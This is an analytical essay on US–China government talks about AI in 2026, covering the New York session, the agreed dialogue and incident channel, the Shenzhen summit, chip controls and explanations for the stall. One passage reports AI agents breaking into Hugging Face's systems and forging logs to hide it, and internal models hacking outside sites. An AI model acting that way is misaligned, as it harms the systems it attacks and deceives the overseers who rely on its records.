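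On 21 July, Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* that the two governments planned to meet before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. Five people had confirmed the plan, but the dates, place and agenda were still open, and Chinese officials had not decided which ministries would take part. Analysts expected Beijing to ask about Mythos, how Washington would control the release of later models, and possible American restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One of Chen's sources said that China wanted technical rather than political discussions, the opposite of what the Americans had complained of after Geneva.

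Senior officials kept in touch by other means. Bessent and Greer spoke to He Lifeng by video for more than an hour at the end of July to prepare for Xi's visit, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). In late August, experts and officials discussed AI guardrails at a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial dialogue on AI, was sounding out Chinese counterparts on American proposals. Kratsios met the Chinese science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina in early September. Bessent reported "limited" exchanges on AI with Chinese officials at another G20 meeting.

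By then a new kind of incident had added to the case for talks. In July nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and forged logs to hide what they had done. Anthropic also disclosed that its internal models had hacked outside sites. Bessent's protocol was meant to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, but in these cases the models had escaped their makers' control. China's cyberspace regulator warned publicly of "extreme AI loss of control risks", a subject that Chinese delegates had reportedly dismissed as academic two years earlier. The change supports Sullivan's view that the delegates' indifference was at least partly sincere, since it weakened once incidents occurred. But China also had an interest in drawing attention to accidents at American companies.

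Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported the proposed agenda on 4 September. The United States wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks carried out with AI, and had suggested that companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent them. It also intended to raise the copying of American models. He Lifeng might lead for China, or possibly Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee who coordinates technology policy. Chen's sources said Chinese officials had repeatedly stressed the importance of the talks and saw them as a major result of the coming summit.

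At about the same time, a CCTV article attacked Anthropic and set two principles for any discussion. It said the two sides should first distinguish genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and the United States should then prove that any rules bound its own companies before asking China to restrict the release of models. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that many observers took the article as a signal of Beijing's terms. The centre, a liberal think tank in Washington, argued that the second demand was easier to meet than it sounded, because the US government had already restricted American models but not Chinese open-weight ones. It urged the two governments to discuss slowing the development of the most advanced AI, as more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had asked in an open letter.

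On 8 September, Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." American officials had not yet held a formal session in which they could ask the Chinese about one.

Even the date was in doubt. A White House official said that "there is currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid-September", according to GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*, and a Treasury spokesperson told Reuters that the two sides "may meet in October". The two governments are not known to have held an official session on AI between the Beijing summit and mid-September. As in the autumn of 2024, both had accepted the idea of a meeting but had not set a date. This time, however, their presidents were due to meet within weeks, and Chinese officials wanted something on AI to announce then.

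## Washington and Shenzhen, September to November 2026: the dialogue re-established

US and Chinese officials discussed AI in New York on Sunday 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House. A White House official had denied that any such meeting was planned for mid-September. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met He Lifeng and Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator, at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bank lent its rooms because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of midtown, and that it took no part in the talks. Working-level teams continued the talks on Monday.

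### The proposal in New York

Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He described a communication channel, not a treaty, and told reporters that it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. The American side had also planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agentic systems, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

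The proposal required little of Beijing. A promise to report accidents does not limit AI capabilities, so Chinese officials had less reason to suspect a trap. The promise would also apply to both countries, and Washington might well have had more to report at first, since the best-known incidents of the summer had involved American models.

Greer said that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. American delegates had also ruled out discussing the controls in Geneva in 2024, but the Chinese delegates raised them anyway. In New York, He and Li had less need to raise them in the AI discussion, because they were negotiating trade with the same Americans at the same meeting. Chinese officials have not confirmed Greer's account, and he may have meant only that the Americans declined to discuss the controls.

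Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI. Xinhua's account, which ran as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. It listed AI alongside trade and investment and did not mention the American proposal, as Stanciuc noted. The two sides agreed to meet again on AI but chose no date, place or format. They had reached about the same point in August 2024, but this time their presidents met in the same week.

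### Two accounts of the September agreement

Xi's state visit lasted from Wednesday 23 to Friday 25 September. The White House published its account of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late that Friday night. Xinhua published the Chinese account of the AI agreement, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), on Saturday. It is only a few sentences long. The table shows what each government published on AI.

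| Subject | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two countries "agreed to establish" it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | The next exchange, by November 2026 | The next round, in November |
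| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Terminology | Both sides will refer to AI as "super intelligence" | No mention |

The two accounts describe the dialogue's purpose and the incident channel so similarly that officials had probably agreed on the wording, as they seem to have done for the Lima statement. They had not managed to agree on wording for the AI channel at Woodside, in August 2024 or in May 2026. The phrase "risks and benefits" combined Bessent's emphasis on threats with Beijing's emphasis on development.

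Beijing continued to stress the benefits of dialogue with the United States, which on 28 September it called an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

Both governments wrote of a "next" meeting, which implies that they had already held one. They probably meant the New York meeting, since Chinese state media had described it as a dialogue on AI-related issues. If so, the second official session on AI took place 28 months after Geneva, as part of a trade negotiation, and neither government had announced it as a session of an AI dialogue. The earlier meeting they had in mind may instead have been Geneva. In either case, the end of the stall could be dated to the September talks, the September agreement or the next meeting.

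Xinhua named no chair, ministry or regular schedule for the dialogue, and press accounts of the White House fact sheet mention none. In Geneva the two governments had at least listed the bodies that attended. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the working groups it set up because they might stop disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

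### One dialogue with two names

The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, but Chinese official usage does not support this. Xinhua's September notice uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the Shenzhen meeting two months later, Trump proposes more cooperation on farm goods, energy and *chaoji zhineng* (super intelligence), while Xi speaks of *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary term for AI. Chinese officials seem willing to translate Trump's term when they report his words, but they have not adopted it themselves. Perhaps they agreed only that the Americans could use it for the dialogue.

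The translation may mislead, because *chaoji zhineng* is also the usual Chinese term for superintelligence. A Chinese reader could think that Trump had offered to cooperate on machines far beyond human ability. English readers could be misled too, because Reuters spelled the administration's term as one word in November. In headlines about the two presidents discussing "superintelligence", the word refers to AI.

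The difference in names has little practical effect for now. "SI incidents" in the American account and "AI-related incidents" in the Chinese one mean the same thing, as long as Washington uses "SI" for all AI. A binding agreement would need one term with one definition, and the Brookings–Tsinghua experts spent years on a glossary of far less contested words.

### How an incident channel would work

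Berkowitz reported that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". An AI incident is harder to report than a missile launch, however, because somebody at a company has to notice it and tell the government. Officials then have to judge it serious enough to pass a warning to people in the other capital who can understand and act on it. The two governments have explained the channel's purpose but very few of these steps.

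Bessent gave the fullest description of the channel. He said each government "should be able to" alert the other quickly when one of its own models was involved in a serious incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). EconoTimes added that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

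| Question | What officials have said | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | The American proposal covered events that amount to threats to national security | The threshold, and whether China accepts it |
| Which government gives the warning? | The one whose models are involved | Whether this includes models that anyone can download, or that customers abroad are running |
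| Is a warning compulsory? | Each side "should be able to" send one | Whether either side must |
| Who sends and receives it? | Nothing | The agency, its hours and its technical staff |
| What does the warning contain? | It should be prompt | A time limit and a minimum of detail |
| What must the recipient do? | Nothing | Whether to reply, help, keep the warning secret or hold back from retaliating |

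The definition is the hardest of these questions. American officials already have a broad account of AI incidents for use at home. In May, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, held a workshop with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) gives the resulting categories, which include cyberattacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. These categories help show where a channel with China would run into trouble.

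An attack on an AI system might mean the theft of a company's most advanced model. Washington would be unlikely to alert Beijing to such a theft, given its complaints about Chinese copying of American models. The two governments are more likely to warn each other about misuse, since both fear criminals and terrorists. But the company that made a model may not know who is using it, and its government may know even less.

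The channel makes most sense for malfunctions and unintended actions. If the OpenAI-based agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese telecoms company instead, Chinese investigators would have traced the intrusion to American systems and had to guess whether the US government had ordered it. With an early warning, they could have learned which systems were responsible and what the operator was doing to stop them, which might have kept Beijing from treating an accident as an attack by the US government.

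A warning would work only if it came quickly and the recipient believed it. OpenAI would first have to discover what its agents were doing, which forged logs are designed to hide, and then tell American officials before it was sure of the facts. Chinese officials would have reason to suspect a cover story, and the Green-Land and Blue-Land role-play had shown how hard that suspicion is to dispel. They would be more likely to believe a warning from Washington if they already knew how American companies tested and monitored their models.

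Each government also has reasons to keep quiet, because a warning may reveal what a model can do, or a weakness that the other side could exploit. These risks are small when an incident is already visible abroad, and an explanation is then useful. But a government gains little by reporting an incident that happened entirely inside a laboratory. A voluntary channel is therefore likely to be used mainly for incidents that the other side would have found out about anyway, and would do little to reveal failures that companies and governments would rather hide. Warnings about visible incidents would still be worth having, because a misunderstanding is most dangerous when one country can see the damage and has to guess at the intention.

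Open-weight models fit the arrangement badly. If criminals used a Chinese one in an attack, the company that published it and the Chinese government might not hear of the attack before the victim did. Bessent said in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. Beijing could not give Washington notice of attacks it did not know about, but if the channel excluded those attacks, it would leave out the Chinese models that worried Bessent most.

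The channel's usefulness will depend partly on who staffs it. The Treasury led the American side in New York and has the president's confidence, but technical judgements about AI incidents are far outside its normal work. Before the September summit, the Asia Society argued in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* that each side needs institutions that can define risk thresholds, evaluate what models can do and speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement. It expected a process of at least one to two years that might combine technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures, beginning with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology.

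The American government also has unfinished work at home. NIST listed sharing information about incidents as an area for future work, along with clearer responsibilities for the companies that develop models and for the organisations and people who use them. An official channel to Beijing would be of limited use if American companies were unsure what to report to Washington, or how soon, because the government can only warn Beijing about incidents it knows of. The same must be true of Chinese companies and their government.

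It is also unclear how the channel relates to the military crisis communications that the two governments agreed to speed up at the same summit. An accident with an AI-guided drone could be handled through either. Military lines have a mixed record, since China suspended defence contacts in 2022. If Beijing treats the AI line the same way, it may close the line during a crisis, when both governments would most need it.

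### Bessent's speech and the November chip rules

Bessent set out an agenda for the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quoted his prepared remarks. Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

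The American analysts MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended a very similar agenda over the summer. They suggested discussing cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, and wanted to exclude both export controls and access to American models. Bessent's agenda is closer to the technical seminar the Americans had wanted in Geneva than to arms control.

Comparing testing practices could be informative, because Chinese companies must pass official safety evaluations, whereas the cybersecurity reviews that Trump set up in June are voluntary. American officials could explain what their reviews look for but could not promise that every American company would submit a model. The CCTV article published before the September summit had already pressed Washington on this weakness.

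On Monday 16 November, six days after Bessent's speech, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls. The new measures further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Renting had let Chinese companies get round the earlier rules, because they could train models on Nvidia's best chips in another country without importing any.

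The measures added to the older limits on what China could buy. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip Chinese customers could get a licence to buy, and that few had ordered it. He attributed this to Beijing's efforts to build its own supply of chips, and thought China was "probably many years behind" in doing so. In May, Fudan University had blamed the terms of sale, so the two sides still disagreed about why trade was weak.

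American politics also affected the timing. The administration faced allegations that a Chinese intelligence asset had been close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had just resigned. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets. Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had disagreed over chip restrictions, though Bessent played this down after the summit. It is hard to tell how much of the decision came from the Nvidia episode and how much from the long-standing effort to close gaps in the controls.

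Beijing did not let the new rules disrupt the meeting. Trump landed in Shenzhen two days later for the APEC summit, and Xi welcomed him at the airport, which Xi had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, Ng reported. In the spring of 2025, American restrictions on chips and chip-design software had nearly ended the trade truce. This time China was hosting a regional summit, and Ng thought it wanted to show it could sustain engagement with Washington. The truce may also have played a part. The two governments had already extended it to 10 January 2027, and neither would have gained from breaking it early.

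### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for stronger communication and coordination "to guard against safety risks" from AI and to ensure that it always remains under human control. This was a marked change from the Chinese readout of Woodside, which had left out AI's dangers, and it went beyond the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons.

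Xi was describing what the two countries should do, and the readout records no agreement on AI. It does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel, which the presidents had announced less than two months earlier. The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for what Beijing calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The plan may cover AI, but Xinhua did not list its contents.

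Trump gave a different account. He told NBC in an interview that he and Xi had discussed SI, shared a strong interest in it and thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The article converts its dollar sums into yen and its quotations appear to be translations, so Trump's exact words are uncertain. The Chinese readout contains nothing corresponding to "minimum guardrails". The headlines announcing an agreement on guardrails therefore rest on Trump's account alone.

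### Humans in military decisions

Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip. The agreement may be what Trump meant by a minimum.

The scope of the agreement is uncertain even in Bessent's account, as quoted by Reuters. He first applied the principle to "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The first version would cover a single drone choosing its target. Under the last, a commander could approve an operation and let software choose hundreds of targets. Armed forces trying to speed up targeting would find the last version much easier to accept.

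Even Bessent's broadest version is weaker than the Lima statement in one respect, because he spoke of a human being "involved", whereas the statement called for human "control". A person who watches a screen while a system selects targets is involved but may have very little control.

The evidence for the Shenzhen agreement is also weaker. Both governments published the Lima sentence, but so far the public has learned of the Shenzhen agreement from a cabinet member's television interview. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with what Bessent said, but it does not mention the armed forces. On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

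Still, there are reasons to believe Bessent. In May, Beijing confirmed the core of his television announcement within days. Chinese experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks had also already accepted the principle for AI-enabled weapons. Xi probably said something that Bessent could fairly summarise in this way, but Chinese officials have not yet had to say in public whether they would accept his wording as a commitment.

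Bessent thought that US–Chinese rivalry would not affect the agreement. In the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two positions are compatible as long as keeping the promise puts neither military at a disadvantage. A military that fell behind an opponent with faster automated systems would have a strong reason to interpret "major" narrowly.

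### Dialogue without global rules

The administration distinguished the dialogue from regulation. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in response to the September agreement that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, also reported that Kratsios rejected "a globalist scheme of control" and that Washington had asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

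Trump took a similar position. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 19 November he told NBC that minimum guardrails would be good. The same day, he also said he opposed strong regulation meant to control or suppress SI and would not allow it, BigGo Finance reported.

These statements conflict less than they appear to. The administration objected to rules that would limit what American companies could build or sell, but it accepted talks, warnings and a general principle about military decisions, none of which would impose such limits. Kratsios may also have been addressing Americans who distrusted any agreement with Beijing.

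The position conflicts with Chinese policy more than the September announcements suggest. The September notice and the November readout omit both the UN-led framework that China had called for in Geneva and its new international organisation for AI. Beijing appears not to have given up these ideas and has pursued them elsewhere, which probably made the bilateral agreement easier to reach. It also means that Washington may want the dialogue to replace global rules, while Beijing may hope that it could lead to them.

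### Whether the dialogue met in November

The September announcements promised another exchange by November, or in November according to Xinhua. As of 17 November the session had not yet taken place, and Bessent expected it to cover the safety of advanced AI, according to EconoTimes. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that a separate session had taken place.

Perhaps the governments regard the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the presidents' meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and Trump and Xi did discuss AI there. He Lifeng, who had led the Chinese side in New York, attended. But the meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, which left no time to compare methods of testing models, the work Bessent had described nine days earlier. Officials may instead have met quietly before or after the summit,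 as they did in New York, or the session may have been delayed. The available evidence does not show which of these happened.

Trade talks moved faster. The Board of Trade, which the presidents had agreed on in May, held its first formal meeting by video on 13 November, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced that a working group on agriculture would meet soon. George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was relatively easy to advance compared with AI and chip controls, and that both sides might want to build trust by starting with something easy. The board also had a defined task, choosing roughly $30 billion of goods on each side for tariff cuts, while the AI dialogue had no equivalent.

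Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expected that meeting to decide the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. Neither government has said it is preparing to hold a session of the AI dialogue or publish a description of the incident channel before then, though either would give the presidents something to confirm in Miami.

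## Lasting rivalry or passing politics: the explanations tested

The stall is hard to blame on rivalry alone, because the AI channel reopened in 2026 while the dispute over chips was getting worse. A change of government alone doesn't seem to explain it either, since the second round of talks lapsed in 2024 while Biden, Xi, Sullivan and Wang Yi were all still in office. The events of 2026 also suggest a third explanation, that governments start talking about a danger once they can see it. The three explanations lead to different expectations about when officials should have met and what they should have agreed.

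### Rivalry

According to a summary by AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that the harder each country seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become, unless they adopt shared guardrails. Chip controls fit this pattern. American restrictions lead Beijing to spend heavily on a domestic chip industry, and American officials, seeing a rival trying harder to catch up, then tighten the controls. The structural explanation is persuasive because this cycle does not require anyone to be incompetent or opposed to dialogue, and different people in the same posts would probably act in much the same way.

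The US aim of leading China in AI has outlasted a change of president. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* describes a "Sullivan doctrine", under which the Biden administration sought to stay several generations ahead in semiconductors and AI. Trump discarded much of Biden's AI policy but kept that aim. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that a Fox News interviewer asked him in May 2026 whether he and Xi had agreed on guardrails. He said they had talked about it and soon added, "We are leading China by a lot".

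Chinese officials are just as determined to catch up. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from closing the gap. George Chen of The Asia Group told them that China sees a "zero sum" American mindset as the main problem in the competition.

In Washington, China hawks hold this view most firmly. Fudan University groups Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, with the Council on Foreign Relations and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank. According to Fudan, they suspect that Beijing joins AI talks to gain time and delay technological decoupling, and the foundation thinks past technology dialogues involved much process but produced little of substance. Fudan has little reason to portray American hawks favorably, but McGuire's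 own writing matches its description. Camp and Bachman add two obstacles that no change in chip policy would remove. The governments disagree about the UN's role in governing AI and about the values that the rules should express.

If rivalry caused the stall, we would expect the chip dispute to come up under both presidents, talks to weaken when Washington tightens its controls, and neither government to accept a limit that requires it to give anything up. McGuire would also expect China to concede more as the American lead grows.

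### Elections, staff and calendars

The contingent explanation starts with the Geneva meeting, which left behind no staff, calendar or joint project. The AI talks therefore depended on a few people who wanted them. By the end of January 2025 most of those people on the American side had left, and the new administration is not known to have given anyone else the task.

Ryan Hass blames poor preparation for what went wrong in Geneva, and Sullivan recalls that his successors were not interested. The Asia Society argues more generally that the two governments are trying to put guardrails around a fast-moving technology without the "bureaucratic scaffolding" to develop agreements or carry them out. On this view, even a willing president would need officials to do the work between summits.

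Fudan University's history of the channel also fits. It says that after Trump returned to office, a second round that was "originally scheduled" was "not launched as planned". If that dating is right, the election ended the talks. But the history gives no reason for the failure, and the Chinese announcement of August 2024 had not set a date for the second round.

Changes of personnel and schedule can also explain the recovery. In 2026 Bessent, who had the president's confidence, took up the subject, and Trump and Xi planned four meetings in one year, at each of which they would need results to announce. Camp and Bachman had proposed a meeting of the two presidents in April 2025 as a possible catalyst for further dialogue. Ng reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." Trump was being polite to his host, but supporters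 of the contingent explanation would agree that it matters who is in charge, and would worry about what happens after the two men leave office.

A crowded calendar can also reduce how much is covered in the talks that do take place. After the Washington summit, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account belonging to China's state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that people close to the Chinese negotiators said time had been very short and the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. The broadcaster had an interest in explaining why the September agreement contained so little, but the timetable makes the explanation believable.

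If politics of this kind caused the stall, talks should start and stop with changes in officials and the political calendar. Whether Washington is tightening or relaxing its chip controls at the time should make little difference.

### Visible danger

R. David Edelman, a veteran of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said in the Brookings podcast that if any issue seems to unite the two countries, it is "mutual anxiety" about what AI could do to their national security. Lizzi Lee, writing for DigiChina, thought the momentum before the Beijing summit came at least partly from Claude Mythos, which had turned AI risk from "abstract, feel-good governance language" into a discussion of weaknesses in real networks. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* likewise called Mythos a "gamechanger" and urged Washington to seek common ground with China on keeping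 such models from criminals and terrorists.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua explained to Lim and Kok why danger could bring rivals together. An incident channel, he said, "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust", only to admit that they share vulnerabilities. Supporters of the structural explanation treat distrust as the obstacle, but Sun argues that two governments can distrust each other completely and still want to know whether an attack was an accident.

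Danger can also make rivalry worse, because a government frightened by a model has a reason to want a better one. Washington responded to Mythos in June 2026 by restricting foreign access to it. In September, Dario Amodei, whose company built the model, published an essay that called for slowing down AI development for safety but also warned that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the world. Lee noted that Beijing sees agentic AI as a chance to leap ahead, and she expected it to write guardrails and speed up deployment at the same time.

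If danger drives the talks, they should begin soon after an alarming event and focus on the kind of harm people have just seen. This should hold whether relations between the two countries are good or bad.

### The five episodes compared

The ratings below are judgements based on the public record. "Interest" means the leaders' interest in official talks on AI, not in AI itself, which both governments have cared a great deal about throughout.

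| Episode | Leaders' interest | Chip disputes | Perceived danger | Responsible ministry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Moderate. The presidents had promised talks and left them to mid-level officials | High. China raised the controls in the session | Higher in Washington than in Beijing | National Security Council and State Department; Chinese foreign ministry | One session, with no date for another |
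| August 2024 to January 2025 | Low for the talks, high for the nuclear statement | High, with new rules in December and January | Low, except about nuclear weapons | The same bodies | Second round agreed but not held; Lima statement |
| 2025 | Low in Washington, mild in Beijing | High, though Washington began to bargain over some chips | Low | No clear owner in Washington; Treasury ran the trade talks | No known session |
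| Beijing, May 2026 | High | Moderate. Washington had approved H200 sales, but no chips had arrived | High after Mythos | Treasury; Beijing had not settled its team | Dialogue agreed; no session for four months |
| Washington and Shenzhen, September to November 2026 | High | High, with new rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting | High after the summer's incidents | Treasury; Vice Premier He Lifeng's trade team | Session in New York; dialogue and incident channel agreed; no separate November session announced |

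Chip disputes were serious in nearly every period, so they cannot explain on their own why officials met in some and not in others. The leaders' interest matches the results best, but the match is partly circular because outsiders judge that interest mostly by what the leaders agree to do. Vance's Paris speech and the dismissal of the staff who had handled the subject are independent evidence of low American interest in 2025. There is almost no such evidence about Beijing's interest in the autumn of 2024.

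The responsible ministry changed once, when the trade negotiators took over from the diplomats. On 24 September 2026 China's Commerce Ministry described the New York exchange as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry expected to handle follow-up work under the same mechanism, so the "next" meeting promised in the September announcements probably meant the next after New York. This arrangement gives the AI talks negotiators who have real authority and meet often, but it also makes AI a minor item on a long list. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges* (2026) mentions AI only in its last sentence, after the trade business.

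Fudan University expected in May that the trade teams would steer the AI talks towards export controls. According to the American account, this has not happened so far. Perhaps Chinese negotiators no longer need to bring up chips in AI safety discussions because they can raise them soon afterwards under another agenda item.

Between 2025 and 2026 the leaders' interest, the perceived danger and the responsible ministry all changed together. With only five episodes, counting how many fit each explanation will not show which change mattered. The new chip rules of November 2026 and the lapse of the second round are more informative because each seems to contradict one of the explanations.

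### Talks that outlasted new chip rules

The chip dispute dominated the Geneva meeting, but the two governments still agreed to a second round. They did so even though Sullivan defended the controls that August in an interview on the plane to Beijing, as BNN Bloomberg's *Sullivan Vows in Beijing Trip to Stay Course on China Chip Curbs* (2024) reported.

The American measures of 16 November 2026 were a harder test. According to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where it saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that the chips would end up in China. Data centres anywhere in the world would also need an American licence to supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Beijing condemned the rules the next day,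 a few hours before Trump was due to arrive, and promised to take any countermeasures it thought necessary. Two days later, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's safety risks.

Observers had disagreed about whether dialogue on AI safety could continue despite such friction. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, wrote that the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive had extinguished "already faint hopes" for cooperation. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, quoted Thorbecke and disagreed, expecting the administration and Congress to tighten controls while the dialogue went on. MacCarthy's forecast has been more accurate so far. Discussions also continued after other friction that autumn. On 8 September three US agencies formally accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, and officials from the two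 countries discussed AI in New York twelve days later.

Still, the only evidence that the talks survived the November rules is the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen and Bessent's report of what they agreed about military decisions. On 24 November the Chinese outlet Caixin, in a note beside a commentary by Gilad Abiri, still described the next round as due that month, and no announcement appears to have followed. If Beijing quietly postponed a working session because of the chip rules, the talks weakened much as the structural explanation predicts.

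Chips may also have become a smaller obstacle than they were in 2024. MacCarthy argues that the Chinese authorities no longer want their AI industry to depend on American chips, because Washington could exploit that dependence at any time. Lee describes a divided system, in which China's leading AI companies want the computing power but its security officials distrust the supplier. Tighter American rules help those officials argue for self-sufficiency. IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026) reported that Washington was divided too. Beijing may have hoped that another summit would soften the rules, but the restriction on renting chips abroad must have hurt.

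Supporters of the structural explanation can reasonably reply that the talks survived because they bind nobody. The dialogue is an exchange of views, and neither government has said that it must use the incident channel. Rivals can keep up such talks through almost any quarrel because they give up nothing by staying in them.

The reply is right that the 2026 agreements bind nobody, but neither did the Geneva meeting, and the second round would not have either. If talks without obligations could survive any quarrel, the second round should have taken place. The lack of obligations explains why a quarrel need not end the talks, but not why officials hold them, so something else must have changed between 2024 and 2026.

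The structural explanation also risks becoming impossible to refute, because its supporters can attribute any halt in the talks to rivalry and any continuation to the talks' triviality. They can avoid this by naming in advance an agreement that would surprise them. 玉渊谭天 has suggested a suitable one, writing that the incident channel cannot remain a verbal promise and that the two governments should settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens if one of them does not comply. Such an agreement would require each side to give up some secrecy. If Washington and Beijing accepted it while the chip dispute continued, it would be hard to argue that they keep talking only because the talks are trivial.

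### The lapse of the second round

The contingent explanation, when it relies on a change of staff, can account for the stall in 2025 but not in autumn 2024. Sullivan and Wang had agreed to a second round that August, and the same presidents, advisers and ministries remained in place for almost five months afterwards.

The approaching election is a weak explanation, since the two militaries and the climate envoys still met. The summit calendar does not explain much either, since the presidents' only meeting that autumn, in Lima, could have served as a deadline for the AI talks as it did for the nuclear statement. The remaining explanation from passing politics is that nobody on either side cared enough to set a date. That may well be true, but it does not explain why they were indifferent. A likely reason is the quarrel in Geneva over what the talks were for.

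The danger explanation fits the lapse well. In the autumn of 2024, no AI system had yet done anything that frightened both governments. Both already took the danger of nuclear war seriously, and they reached an agreement on that subject within the same few months. The contrast is suggestive, but the negotiation over the nuclear sentence had begun before the AI channel existed and was handled by more senior people.

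A frank memoir could overturn any of these readings. The structural explanation would be much stronger if it showed that the Americans had proposed dates and Beijing had refused them because of the chip rules, while a date lost to a scheduling conflict would similarly strengthen the contingent explanation.

### Military contacts and arms control

The AI channel has a short history, but the two governments have opened and closed other channels under similar conditions. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks between theatre commanders, the annual meeting of defence policy officials and consultations on safety at sea. The rivalry had been no weaker in July. A single visit by a politician whom the White House did not control led to the cancellations, as the passing-politics explanation would suggest.

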